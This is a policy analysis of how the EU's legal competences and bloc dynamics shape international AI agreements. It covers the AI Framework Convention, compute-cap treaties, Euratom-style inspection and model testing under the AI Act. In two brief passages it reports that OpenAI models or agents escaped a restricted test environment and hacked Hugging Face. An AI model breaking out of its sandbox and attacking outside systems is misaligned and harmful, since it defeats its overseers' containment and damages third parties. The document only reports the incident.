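In November 1992 the Commission agreed with the United States to cut the volume of Europe's subsidised farm exports by 21%. The Commission had unusual freedom to negotiate, and France, the most protectionist member on agriculture, could not stop the deal. France then spent months trying to reopen it. In September 1993, 35 European ministers asked for "clarification" of the deal and informally agreed to approve the wider trade round by consensus, which gave France a veto again. That December the United States accepted changes that let Europe export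 an extra eight million tons of grain. The governments' interests had changed much less than the rules. But the American government also faced a deadline, because its special authority from Congress to conclude the round was about to expire.

Europe made the demands in talks on public contracts. A 1990 directive gave European firms that supplied utilities a 3% price preference, which the Commission offered to drop if American agencies opened their own contracts. In 1993 the United States made a separate deal with Germany, which had opposed the preference from the start. Germany could have ended the European campaign if the Council had needed unanimity, but a majority was enough, and in April 1994 the United States accepted several of the European demands.

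That is a better result than the model predicts for a bloc seeking change abroad. Meunier explains that Europe could threaten to worsen conditions for American companies in its market, which gave the US government a reason to change its position. This exception could matter for AI, because access to the European market is one of the few things the Union can offer or withhold.

European countries had no common negotiator on aviation, so the United States could deal with them one at a time. When it wanted to liberalise transatlantic flights, France, Germany and the United Kingdom resisted. The United States signed an agreement with the Netherlands in September 1992 and then approached other small countries, whose airlines wanted more routes. The Union's ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate in June 1996, but only on secondary questions. By then several members had given the United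 States much of what it wanted.

The negotiations on the Framework Convention fit the theory fairly well. European governments refused to accept new duties on national security, and the final treaty left the subject out. The Union wanted other countries to accept new duties concerning private companies, but it had to give way. This does not prove the theory, because governments outside the Union also resisted duties on national security. Meunier's own evidence is three trade disputes with one partner, all from the 1990s.

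### Does cohesion bring success?

Early research on the Union's foreign relations mostly assumed that more unity would bring more influence. *Speaking with a Single Voice* (da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier, 2014) introduced a set of studies that tested this assumption. It defines cohesiveness as the degree to which a group agrees on a single message and presents it without members breaking away. The studies found that cohesiveness helped the Union in some cases, made no difference in others and sometimes did harm. Da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier conclude that the result also depends on the setting, including how strong the other side is.

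Heldt compares two trade negotiations in which the Union was highly cohesive. It achieved its aims with Mexico, a much weaker partner, but cohesion was not enough in the Doha round of world trade talks, where it faced countries with comparable bargaining power. Two cases cannot separate the effect of power from the other differences between a bilateral deal and a global round, but they suggest that a united Europe would get further with a country that needs its market than with the United States or China, which have the leading AI companies.

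The Union's campaign for a better position at the United Nations is a cleaner test, because its members were united in both attempts and only the outcome differed. *In quest of a single European Union voice* (Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Galariotis, 2017) reconstructs the campaign from UN documents and 41 interviews with officials and diplomats.

The European Communities had been an observer at the UN since 1974, but the member state holding the Council's rotating presidency spoke for them in the General Assembly and could do so early in debates. The Lisbon Treaty gave that task to the Union's own diplomats, who represented an observer and so had to wait until the major groups and the UN's member states had spoken. In 2010 the Union therefore asked for more rights than any other regional organisation had.

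All the Union's members supported the request, but the Union circulated the text just before the August recess, consulted mainly large states and regional representatives, and based its case on its own Lisbon Treaty. Small states from the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific feared that the UN would become an "organisation of organisations" in which their votes counted for less. On 14 September 2010, the General Assembly voted 76 to 71, with 26 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

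The Union then consulted the whole UN membership and negotiated with the Caribbean states until the night before the second vote. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011) passed on 3 May by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions.

| | Draft of 2010 | Resolution of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals and amendments | The Union may submit them | Oral only, with a vote only if a UN member state requests one |
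| Right of reply | No stated limit | One reply per item, on the Union's own positions |
| Points of order | Yes | No |
| Voting and candidacies | No | No |
| Co-sponsoring resolutions | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |
| Other regional organisations | Only with common external policies and permanent structures | Observers whose members let them speak on their behalf |

The European governments were united in both attempts, so unity cannot explain why only the second succeeded. Blavoukos and colleagues argue that the kind of unity mattered. They distinguish "genuine" coherence, where governments want much the same thing from the start, from "generated" coherence, where they reach a common line only after hard bargaining. Because the governments genuinely agreed on better UN representation, the Union could accept a weaker text without undoing an internal deal. A position that 27 governments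 had put together through a series of concessions might have been impossible to change. This argument is plausible, but the case includes no hard-won internal compromise for comparison.

In AI negotiations, it would help a partner to know whether the Union's position is a shared preference or a compromise among its governments. If the governments all want incident reporting, for example, the Union's negotiator can probably be flexible about the details. If they have accepted a weaker duty on open models in exchange for a stronger one on biological risk, a small change to either could reopen the whole position.

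### How many votes the Union should have

The voting question will arise as soon as the Framework Convention enters into force. Its Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, and can consider amendments. The parties have to adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months. The Council of the EU wants those rules to give the Union 27 votes, one for each member state, although none of those states will be a party.

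The Stockholm Convention's formula would not produce that result, because it gives a bloc one vote for each member that is a party, and here that would be none. The rail convention is a better precedent. It counts the bloc's members that belong to the rail organisation, and all 27 Union members belong to the Council of Europe, the equivalent body here. But both treaties contained their voting rule when the Union joined, whereas here the Union has already ratified and still has to persuade every other party to agree.

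Those parties have some reason to hesitate. The table shows the Union's share of the votes at different sizes of the Conference.

| Other parties | Union with 27 votes | Union with one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the minimum for entry into force | 27 of 31 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 20, all the other signatories so far | 27 of 47 (57%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| 54 | 27 of 81 (33%) | 1 of 55 (2%) |

If decisions needed a simple majority, the Union could outvote everyone else until at least 27 others had joined. If they needed two-thirds of the votes, it could block them alone until there were 54 others. With a single vote, however, a bloc of about 450 million people would have the same voting power as San Marino. One compromise would be to require a majority of the parties as well as a majority of the votes. The Union would have 27 votes, but it could not impose an interpretation that most other parties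 opposed.

Votes in the Conference matter most for recommendations and interpretation. Amendments need approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where the 27 governments have their own seats, and they take effect only when every party has accepted them. The Union could therefore block an amendment even if it had only one vote in the Conference.

If the Union cannot get 27 votes despite its best efforts, the Council of the EU wants the Commission to propose letting the member states join alongside the Union. This fallback could help the Union in the talks on the rules, because a country that refused it 27 votes might later face 27 separate European parties that still had to follow the Union's common position. But the threat would take time to carry out, because each state would have to ratify the agreement.

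Whether the EU speaks with one voice also depends on the Commission. In a statement attached to the 2024 decision to sign, reproduced by the Council of the EU, the Commission promised to "strive" for 27 votes, but said only that it would otherwise consider "other appropriate courses of action". It added that nothing in the decision should interfere with its right to decide what to propose. This conflicts with a recital in the Council's text that says what the Commission should propose, though a recital probably cannot force the Commission to act.

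France replied in advance with a statement insisting on first an attempt to get 27 votes and then, if that failed, a proposal to let the members join. If neither happened, France would consider that the Union's general interest was not being properly defended and would examine "all appropriate steps forward", though it did not name any. Portugal also called the 27 votes a matter of the greatest importance.

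Even in the event of success, France would require the Commission to keep governments fully informed, give them enough time to negotiate positions and faithfully present what the Council had decided. The 2026 decision takes a similar approach. The Council already decides the Union's position on acts with legal effects, but now wants to be involved in forming any position, "whatever its nature". The Commission will also invite each member state to send one representative as part of the Union's delegation.

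The Commission will be the only speaker for the EU, but up to 27 national officials may be sitting behind it. If another party proposes a change to a non-binding recommendation during a meeting, the Commission may have to consult those officials, and possibly Brussels, before it can reply.

### The missing ratifications

No vote can take place until the Convention enters into force. The Union's choice to join alone has made that harder, because three of the five ratifications needed must come from Council of Europe members, and the Union is not a member.

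| | Number |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 46 |
| Of these, represented only by the Union | 27 |
| Members that can supply the three ratifications | 19 |
| Of these, have signed | 15 |
| Of these, have ratified | 0 |

The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, and the Union was still the only one to have ratified. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the Union, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from those 19. The fourth could come from the same group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

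The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the parties would have until spring 2028 to agree on the rules of procedure. The 27-vote question could remain unresolved for well over a year.

In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a GPPi policy brief from December 2025, Hoxtell considered entry into force likely and advised the Union to ratify early because the first parties would design the Conference. The Union has followed that advice, but it cannot start designing the Conference until others join.

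With a mixed agreement, any three of the 27 could have met the Council of Europe requirement. Seven current member states ratified the trade agreement with Canada in its first year, so three ratifications seem a modest requirement for a less contested treaty. The Council's fallback cannot supply them, because it applies only if the Union fails to get its 27 votes, and the negotiations on those votes begin only after the treaty is in force. Member states could help bring the treaty into force only if the Council changed its plan.

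Future negotiators could avoid the problem by counting a bloc that joins alone as if each of its members had ratified. Other countries might object that one decision in Brussels could then bring a treaty into force for everyone. Requiring at least three ratifications from outside any single bloc, for example, would help address that objection.

### Unity that no law compels

Most blocs have no equivalent of the PFOS judgment. The Group of 77 (G77) is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, usually with China. It agrees on positions by consensus, and the country that chairs it presents them. Its members have not transferred any power to it. They join treaties and vote separately, and they can abandon the common position without breaking any law.

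In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after months of talks in which the G77 and China negotiated as a group. The group includes India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and many small states with hardly any AI industry. Members' interests differ on how strictly to regulate developers, but nearly all of them gain from training, access to technology and seats on international bodies. The group's statements in UN talks on digital technology have concentrated on those subjects.

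The resulting panel reflects these priorities. It has 40 experts, with no more than two from the same country or institution, and one of its two chairs must come from a developing country. Its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and it does not cover military AI. The G77 was probably not the only cause of these limits, since the United States and other governments also had reasons to avoid a panel that could tell them what to do.

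The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the G77, but no court could examine whether they had departed from a common strategy, as the Court of Justice did with Sweden.

The African Union has 55 members, permanent institutions and a continental AI strategy, which it endorsed in July 2024. But national governments have to turn its plans into law. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, needed only 15 ratifications but did not enter into force until 2023. An outside government that reached an understanding on AI with the African Union might still have to wait for dozens of national decisions.

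A consensus can also be hard to change. In 2005, African leaders agreed to demand permanent seats with a veto on the UN Security Council. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan were also campaigning for new permanent seats and needed African votes, but were willing to postpone the question of a veto. The African Union refused to drop its demand, and neither plan succeeded. This resembles the rigid unity that Blavoukos and colleagues describe, although no legal duty held the African members together.

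The charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) makes consensus the basic principle for decisions, including those on rules that members would apply to themselves. This kept ASEAN's February 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics to what every member could accept. The guide is voluntary and leaves each country free to choose its own laws. Consensus did not stop Vietnam from going further with a binding AI law, which it passed in December 2025.

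Blocs that decide by consensus can still adopt texts with substance. In January 2024 the African Union adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace, which holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. But that duty falls mostly on countries with powerful cyber forces, few of which are African. Members of a consensus bloc can easily agree on what outsiders should do or provide, but find it much harder to agree on duties for their own companies and agencies, because any member can refuse at the start or leave later.

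A government that wants a UN resolution on AI safety would therefore benefit from winning the support of the G77, whose members make up more than two-thirds of the General Assembly. The group's support would also help persuade its members to join a treaty that imposes obligations on laboratories, but each member would still have to sign. Regional blocs may gain a larger role in these talks. According to the United Nations, speakers for the African Union, the Caribbean Community and the Arab Group treated the rights granted to the European Union in 2011 as a precedent. Those rights would allow a bloc to speak in the General Assembly, but not to vote or bind its members.

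## What the limits mean for an agreement on computing power

An agreement on computing power, or "compute", would monitor or limit the chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Compute is easier to police than software or ideas because the most capable models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. It is an awkward subject for the European Union because chips are a trade matter and AI models belong to the single market, but defence ministries and intelligence services use the same hardware.

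### What a compute agreement might contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

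To enforce this, governments would first have to find the chips. The draft combines mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, data on power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent outside a monitored facility, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the monitoring. The draft also includes export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, limits on research into better training methods, and sanctions against countries that refuse to take part.

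An H100 at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². The limit on unmonitored chips therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule.

Counting chips does not show what they are calculating. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training run. Inspectors would then have to examine some of the company's most valuable secrets.

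Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Governments could start with smaller steps, such as declaring their large data centres and coordinating chip exports.

### An executive council that begins with two members

The draft's Executive Council would start with the United States and China. Other states with significant power, or with specific leverage over AI development, might join later. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. The remaining states would join the coalition and follow its rules.

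Europe's clearest leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government might therefore have the best claim of any European government to a seat on the Executive Council, even though trade policy is an exclusive power of the Union. Article 34 TEU already requires member states on the United Nations Security Council to defend the Union's positions and interests, as far as their duties under the UN Charter allow. A Dutch seat could work in a similar way, but the other 26 governments would have to trust the Netherlands with decisions about their data centres.

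The thresholds are a harder problem because the draft allows them to be changed after the agreement takes effect. The Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council may object within three months. Under the draft, the United States and China could presumably change a stricter threshold without any European vote. The Council's right to decide the Union's position in a treaty body is of little use if the Union has no seat there. The Union would find the text more acceptable if it gave the Union a seat of its own, or let each party reject a new threshold within a fixed period. The second option would weaken the agreement, because a party could reject a stricter threshold that a new danger required.

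Canada has proposed a softer body, a Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, whose members include the Commission, the European Central Bank and authorities from several member states. A similar arrangement would be familiar to the EU, although the Financial Stability Board only makes recommendations.

### Five clauses

The second column of this table describes rules in force. The other columns are analysis, since no court or Union institution has assessed such a treaty.

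| Clause | Existing Union law | Competence | Likely signatory | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reporting | Energy Efficiency Directive, for sites of at least 500 kW | Shared, and exclusive where the treaty may affect Union rules | Union alone | Secrecy about sensitive sites |
| Chip exports | Dual-use export regulation, with licences from national authorities | Exclusive | Union alone, unless it empowers its members to join | Governments with a chip industry to protect |
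| Training cap | AI Act presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, but no ban | Probably exclusive for models on the market, less clear for research | Union, perhaps with its members | Conflict with the AI Act, and freedom of research |
| On-site inspection | Commission powers over AI models, but no chip inspectors | Shared until the Union legislates | Union and its members | Trade secrets and foreign officials on national territory |
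| Military or intelligence compute | None, as the AI Act exempts it | Member states | Each member state | Refusal by the government concerned |

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report each year on matters such as energy and water use. At about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server, 500 kilowatts supports nearly 400 chips. That is around 25 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored groups of chips, so the European register would miss many sites that the treaty would cover. The register also does not count AI chips, and it exempts data centres that work exclusively for defence or civil protection. A treaty could extend the register to chips. Because Union law already requires reports from these operators, the Commission would have a fair argument for negotiating that extension on its own.

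The Union's power is strongest over chip exports. In *Werner* and *Leifer* in 1995, the Court of Justice held that restrictions on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, belong to trade policy even when they serve security aims. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 now sets a common list of such goods, and a 2025 update added some advanced computing chips. But national authorities issue the licences, and they may also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did for some of ASML's machines in 2023.

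The Union could therefore promise a common export rule, which the 27 member states would apply through their own licensing systems. One government might still approve a sale that another would have refused. A partner could ask for common licensing criteria and advance notice of large shipments, without asking governments to give up their licensing powers.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not forbid training it. The draft treaty's ban on training begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would thus prohibit new training runs of this size, which are too small to trigger the Act's presumption.

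If the Council again instructed the Commission to keep a treaty consistent with the AI Act, the Commission could hardly accept this ban. The Council would have to write different negotiating directives, or the legislators would have to change the Act. A notification duty at 10²⁵ floating-point operations would be much easier to agree on, but it would add little in Europe.

The Union's power to accept a cap without its member states is less certain. The draft treaty could clearly affect common rules for models on the European market. But it also restricts research, which the Act largely leaves out, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. A clause forbidding a university to study certain algorithms would be the part most likely to be challenged in court.

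The Commission already inspects company premises in competition cases, and the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models. Neither power gives foreign officials access to a data centre in Frankfurt. Member states control policing on their territory, so they would probably insist on signing the treaty themselves. The Council might approve the treaty by qualified majority if foreign policy were only incidental to it, but it would still need unanimity each time it wanted to impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules.

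### Euratom and the outside inspectors

European governments have already negotiated over outside inspectors in another strategic industry. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has operated under its own treaty since 1958. The treaty lets the Commission send inspectors to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. They have access to the places, data and people concerned, and if an operator refuses, the Commission can seek an order from the president of the Court of Justice. In 1990 the Commission placed part of a German fuel company under administration for four months after the company exported enriched uranium by mistake. The inspections do not cover material that a state is specially processing for defence or keeps at a military site afterwards.

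In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Five of Euratom's six members had no such weapons, and they objected because they feared for their industrial secrets. They also disliked that France, which had the bomb and stayed out of the treaty until 1992, would escape inspections that its competitors had to accept. The Soviet Union saw Euratom's own system as allies inspecting one another. The American and Soviet drafts presented in August 1967 were identical, and both left the article on safeguards blank.

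Article III(4) of the final treaty solved the problem by requiring states without nuclear weapons to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This allowed Euratom's members to negotiate as a group, although the clause does not mention Euratom. The five signed the treaty and then withheld ratification until they had a satisfactory agreement.

That agreement dates from 5 April 1973. Its parties were the IAEA, Euratom and seven member states, including Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined. Operators report to Euratom, which keeps the accounts and passes information to the IAEA. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, but may also make independent measurements. Under a protocol, the two organisations coordinate their visits, and at some sites IAEA inspectors observe Euratom's inspectors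 at work.

Each side could defend the agreement at home because Euratom remained the intermediary between its members and the IAEA, while the IAEA did not have to accept any of Euratom's findings on trust. This arrangement slowed entry into force. The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977, almost four years after signature, and a later protocol giving the IAEA wider access, signed in September 1998, did not take effect until April 2004. France and the United Kingdom, as nuclear powers, made separate agreements that excluded their military programmes.

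In a second dispute, Belgium asked the Court of Justice whether Euratom's member states could join a convention without Euratom itself. The convention, then being negotiated, was meant to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. In Ruling 1/78, of November 1978, the Court said they could not, because the convention affected Euratom's powers over safeguards, supply and the ownership of fissile material. Euratom therefore had to be a party alongside its members for the subjects within its powers, although matters such as prosecution and extradition remained national.

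The Court added that outside countries did not need a detailed list of who was responsible for what, calling the division of powers "a domestic question in which third parties have no need to intervene". This gives little reassurance to a government that wants to know who will let its inspectors in. Euratom and its 12 members at the time all ratified the convention on the same day in September 1991, more than 11 years after it had opened for signature.

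### Would the Union stand in between again?

If the Union created an inspectorate for AI chips, it would probably try to make foreign inspectors work through it rather than deal with European companies directly, for the same reasons as before. A company worried about the security of its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, would rather admit an official bound by European law than one from Washington or Beijing. Governments would also want data centres treated the same in every member state. Once Union law governed inspections, the ERTA test would make it hard for a member state to agree on its own to outside inspections.

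The order of events therefore matters somewhat. A partner that wants direct access can negotiate more easily before a European inspectorate exists, because there is no established system to protect. But until then it has to rely on 27 national authorities, some with little expertise. In November 2026 The Future Society and other groups asked the Union to build the capacity to verify AI companies' claims about compute use, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An office with that capacity could one day become the inspectorate that a treaty would have to accommodate.

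The comparison with Euratom is limited, mostly in ways that weaken the Union's position. In 1968 both superpowers wanted West Germany inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its objections counted. The leading AI developers today are American and Chinese. Scher and colleagues base their draft on independent verification by those two countries, and neither would readily accept a European report in place of its own inspection. The 1973 formula might still work if foreign inspectors could repeat European measurements on the spot.

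Euratom also had inspectors, legal powers and years of experience when it negotiated with the IAEA, whereas the Union has no chip inspectorate to defend. And uranium is much easier to verify than compute. An inspector can weigh it, analyse it and seal the container, and anyone diverting it has to move it. But a chip in Finland can train a model for a customer on another continent without leaving its rack. Joint European and foreign teams would therefore have to agree on what they may see inside the machine, a question that never arose in this form with uranium accounting.

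### Military compute, if only the Union joins

The Union has no power over national security, so a compute agreement that it joined without its member states could bind cloud companies and AI developers but would not cover an intelligence service's own data centre.

If a member state's defence ministry owned 1,000 H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, it could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the draft treaty's ban in less than 12 days without breaking any promise. This case is plausible, since France ordered a classified supercomputer for military AI in 2024, although nothing suggests that European defence ministries plan to train frontier models.

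The gap could also grow after the agreement is signed. A government might rent a hall in a commercial data centre and refuse inspectors entry on grounds of national security. The rest of the building would remain under the treaty, but a foreign government could no longer tell how many chips the hall held. Article 346 TFEU strengthens the government's position, because it lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

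The following comparison of remedies is also analysis.

| Remedy | What it would cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed agreement | Company compute through the Union, security compute through its members | All 27 normally have to ratify before it fully applies |
| Separate protocol for states | Security compute in the states that join | Those with the most to hide may stay out |
| Treaty open only to states | Everything, for each member that joins | The Union has no seat, but has to authorise its members |
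| Political declarations by governments | Promises to respect the cap | No inspection and no legal duty |
| Declaration of total chips | The size of security facilities | Their use remains secret |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for the states-only treaty. It covers both military sites and civilian chemical plants, and all 27 Union members belong to it, although the Union does not. A compute treaty on this model would close the legal gap most completely. But the Union would not be a party to it, despite controlling export rules and regulating AI models, and neither the Commission nor Parliament would like that.

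A mixed agreement would keep the Union in the treaty, but a small country with no military AI chips could delay the whole treaty. A separate protocol seems the better choice if the main agreement takes effect only once certain governments have joined both the agreement and the protocol. The negotiators could choose these governments by how much security compute they hold. Naming them would be delicate, and a government might have to reveal roughly how many chips it owned before the negotiators could decide whether to list it.

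As a modest first step, defence ministries could declare how many chips they have in total. Partners could then estimate the largest training run a ministry could carry out in a given time, without asking what it actually runs. These declarations would be useful mainly if inspectors could check the count. The United States and China would have to open comparable facilities to inspection, or European governments could fairly ask why only their defence ministries should do so.

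### Where the Union stood in late 2026

In her State of the Union address in September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries. Pacing could mean anything from voluntary delays to a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

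The Union's leaders held an informal European Council on AI in Dublin in November. The meeting is listed in the French president's diary, beside Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026). Such a meeting can give the Commission political backing but not a negotiating mandate.

The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, then reported that the Union was renewing its push for a global AI pact. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Brussels hoped that a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Union was pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She cited OpenAI agents' hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face as the kind of international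 incident likely to recur.

Congress can pass domestic laws that make an agreement easier to carry out, but the president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. A binding deal before then therefore depends on the president changing course. The Council would also need some time to approve a European mandate for such a deal, judging by how it handled a much weaker text.

That text belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that secures supplies of AI chips, energy and critical minerals. The alliance does not limit AI training, but it is the closest thing to a compute arrangement that the Union has joined. Its founding declaration, quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, includes coordinated enforcement of policies that protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern".

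The Commission wanted the Union to join Pax Silica as a bloc, but Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. On 27 March 2026 the member states' ambassadors did not authorise talks, even though the instrument was to be non-binding. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* attributed the delay to France, which would have voted against. France replied that seven other countries had taken the same line, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). They wanted further clarification and objected that the United States would not negotiate.

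The Commission then gave the governments guarantees about the initiative's governance and their role in it (Agence Europe, *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*). The ambassadors approved participation on 3 June, 68 days after the failed attempt. The Commission signed on behalf of the Union later that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Euronews (2026) reported that American export restrictions cut Europeans off from the most advanced AI models just as Brussels was preparing to join. Both sides were still planning a dialogue on frontier models and chip supplies that summer, but a Commission spokesperson told Axios that the Union's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). If the Commission holds that position, it would be difficult even to discuss with Washington a training cap that requires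 changes to the AI Act.

In November the United States proposed to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports European objections to vague definitions, the use of the word "superintelligence" and the risk to the Union's freedom to regulate. The Chinese news outlet 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which drew on Euronews and the Financial Times, adds that some governments feared broad terms such as "sensitive technologies" would let Washington press its allies into new restrictions. They remembered a 2025 American plan, later withdrawn, that would have given some member states less access to AI chips than others.

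On 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. Four days later the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. None of the signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) is a Union member, and the Commission did not yet have authority to sign. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, with five working groups and no treaty obligations.

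The Union did get one change, a footnote explaining that for some participants "superintelligence" means artificial intelligence, as 观察者网 reports. American officials expected the Commission to sign the supply-chain declaration later that week, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The footnote may be harmless there, but in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, it would make the central prohibition far too wide or impossible to apply.

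Joining Pax Silica could also make it harder for the Union to play a role in any agreement led jointly by Washington and Beijing. On 16 November China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI. China has its own project for an international AI organisation, WAICO, and the Union had received no formal invitation to join it by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

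## What the limits mean for an agreement on testing AI models

Model evaluation is structured testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon. Governments may find testing easier to agree on than limits on computing power, because a test does not forbid anything by itself. But an "agreement on testing" could mean any of four promises, which fall under different parts of Union law. No such treaty exists, so the last column of the table is analysis.

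| Agreement | What governments would promise | Union law it meets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | To test for the same abilities in comparable ways | AI Act, Article 55 | Methods go out of date quickly |
| Shared results | To tell each other what their tests found | AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets |
| Mutual recognition | To accept each other's tests in place of their own | AI Act, Article 39, but only for high-risk systems | The Commission would give up some of its own checks |
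| Duty to test before release | To keep untested models off the market | AI Act, Articles 55 and 92 | The Act requires no official test before release |

The Union would probably have exclusive competence over all four of these promises if they were binding and concerned models on the European market, because the AI Act already regulates how developers evaluate such models and who checks them. But member states may also pursue joint research on test methods, and only they can regulate models that an intelligence service builds for its own use.

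### What the AI Act requires of developers

*Article 55* of the Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes online, lists the duties of providers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against cyberattacks.

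Developers run these tests themselves or hire someone to run them, and no authority has to approve the results before release. Developers may show that they comply by following an approved code of practice until a European standard exists, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. An international test method could therefore enter European practice through the code or the standard, without an amendment to the Act.

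A treaty that only required developers to test their own models before release would add little in Europe, but one that required an official test would go well beyond the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research and development before they reach the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, because it generally exempts testing before release. The exemption is incomplete, since Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. Even so, a licence for every powerful model would, like a cap on training, conflict with a mandate that required consistency with the Act.

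The Commission can test models itself, but only as part of an investigation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when it has too little information to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, if the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,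 according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

These provisions started at different times. The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* and, for the last row, its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Provision | In force or applicable from |
|---|---|
| Article 39, foreign assessment bodies | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55, duties of developers | 2 August 2025 |
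| Article 78, confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 92, evaluations by the Commission, and fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Detailed rules on evaluations | 10 August 2026 |

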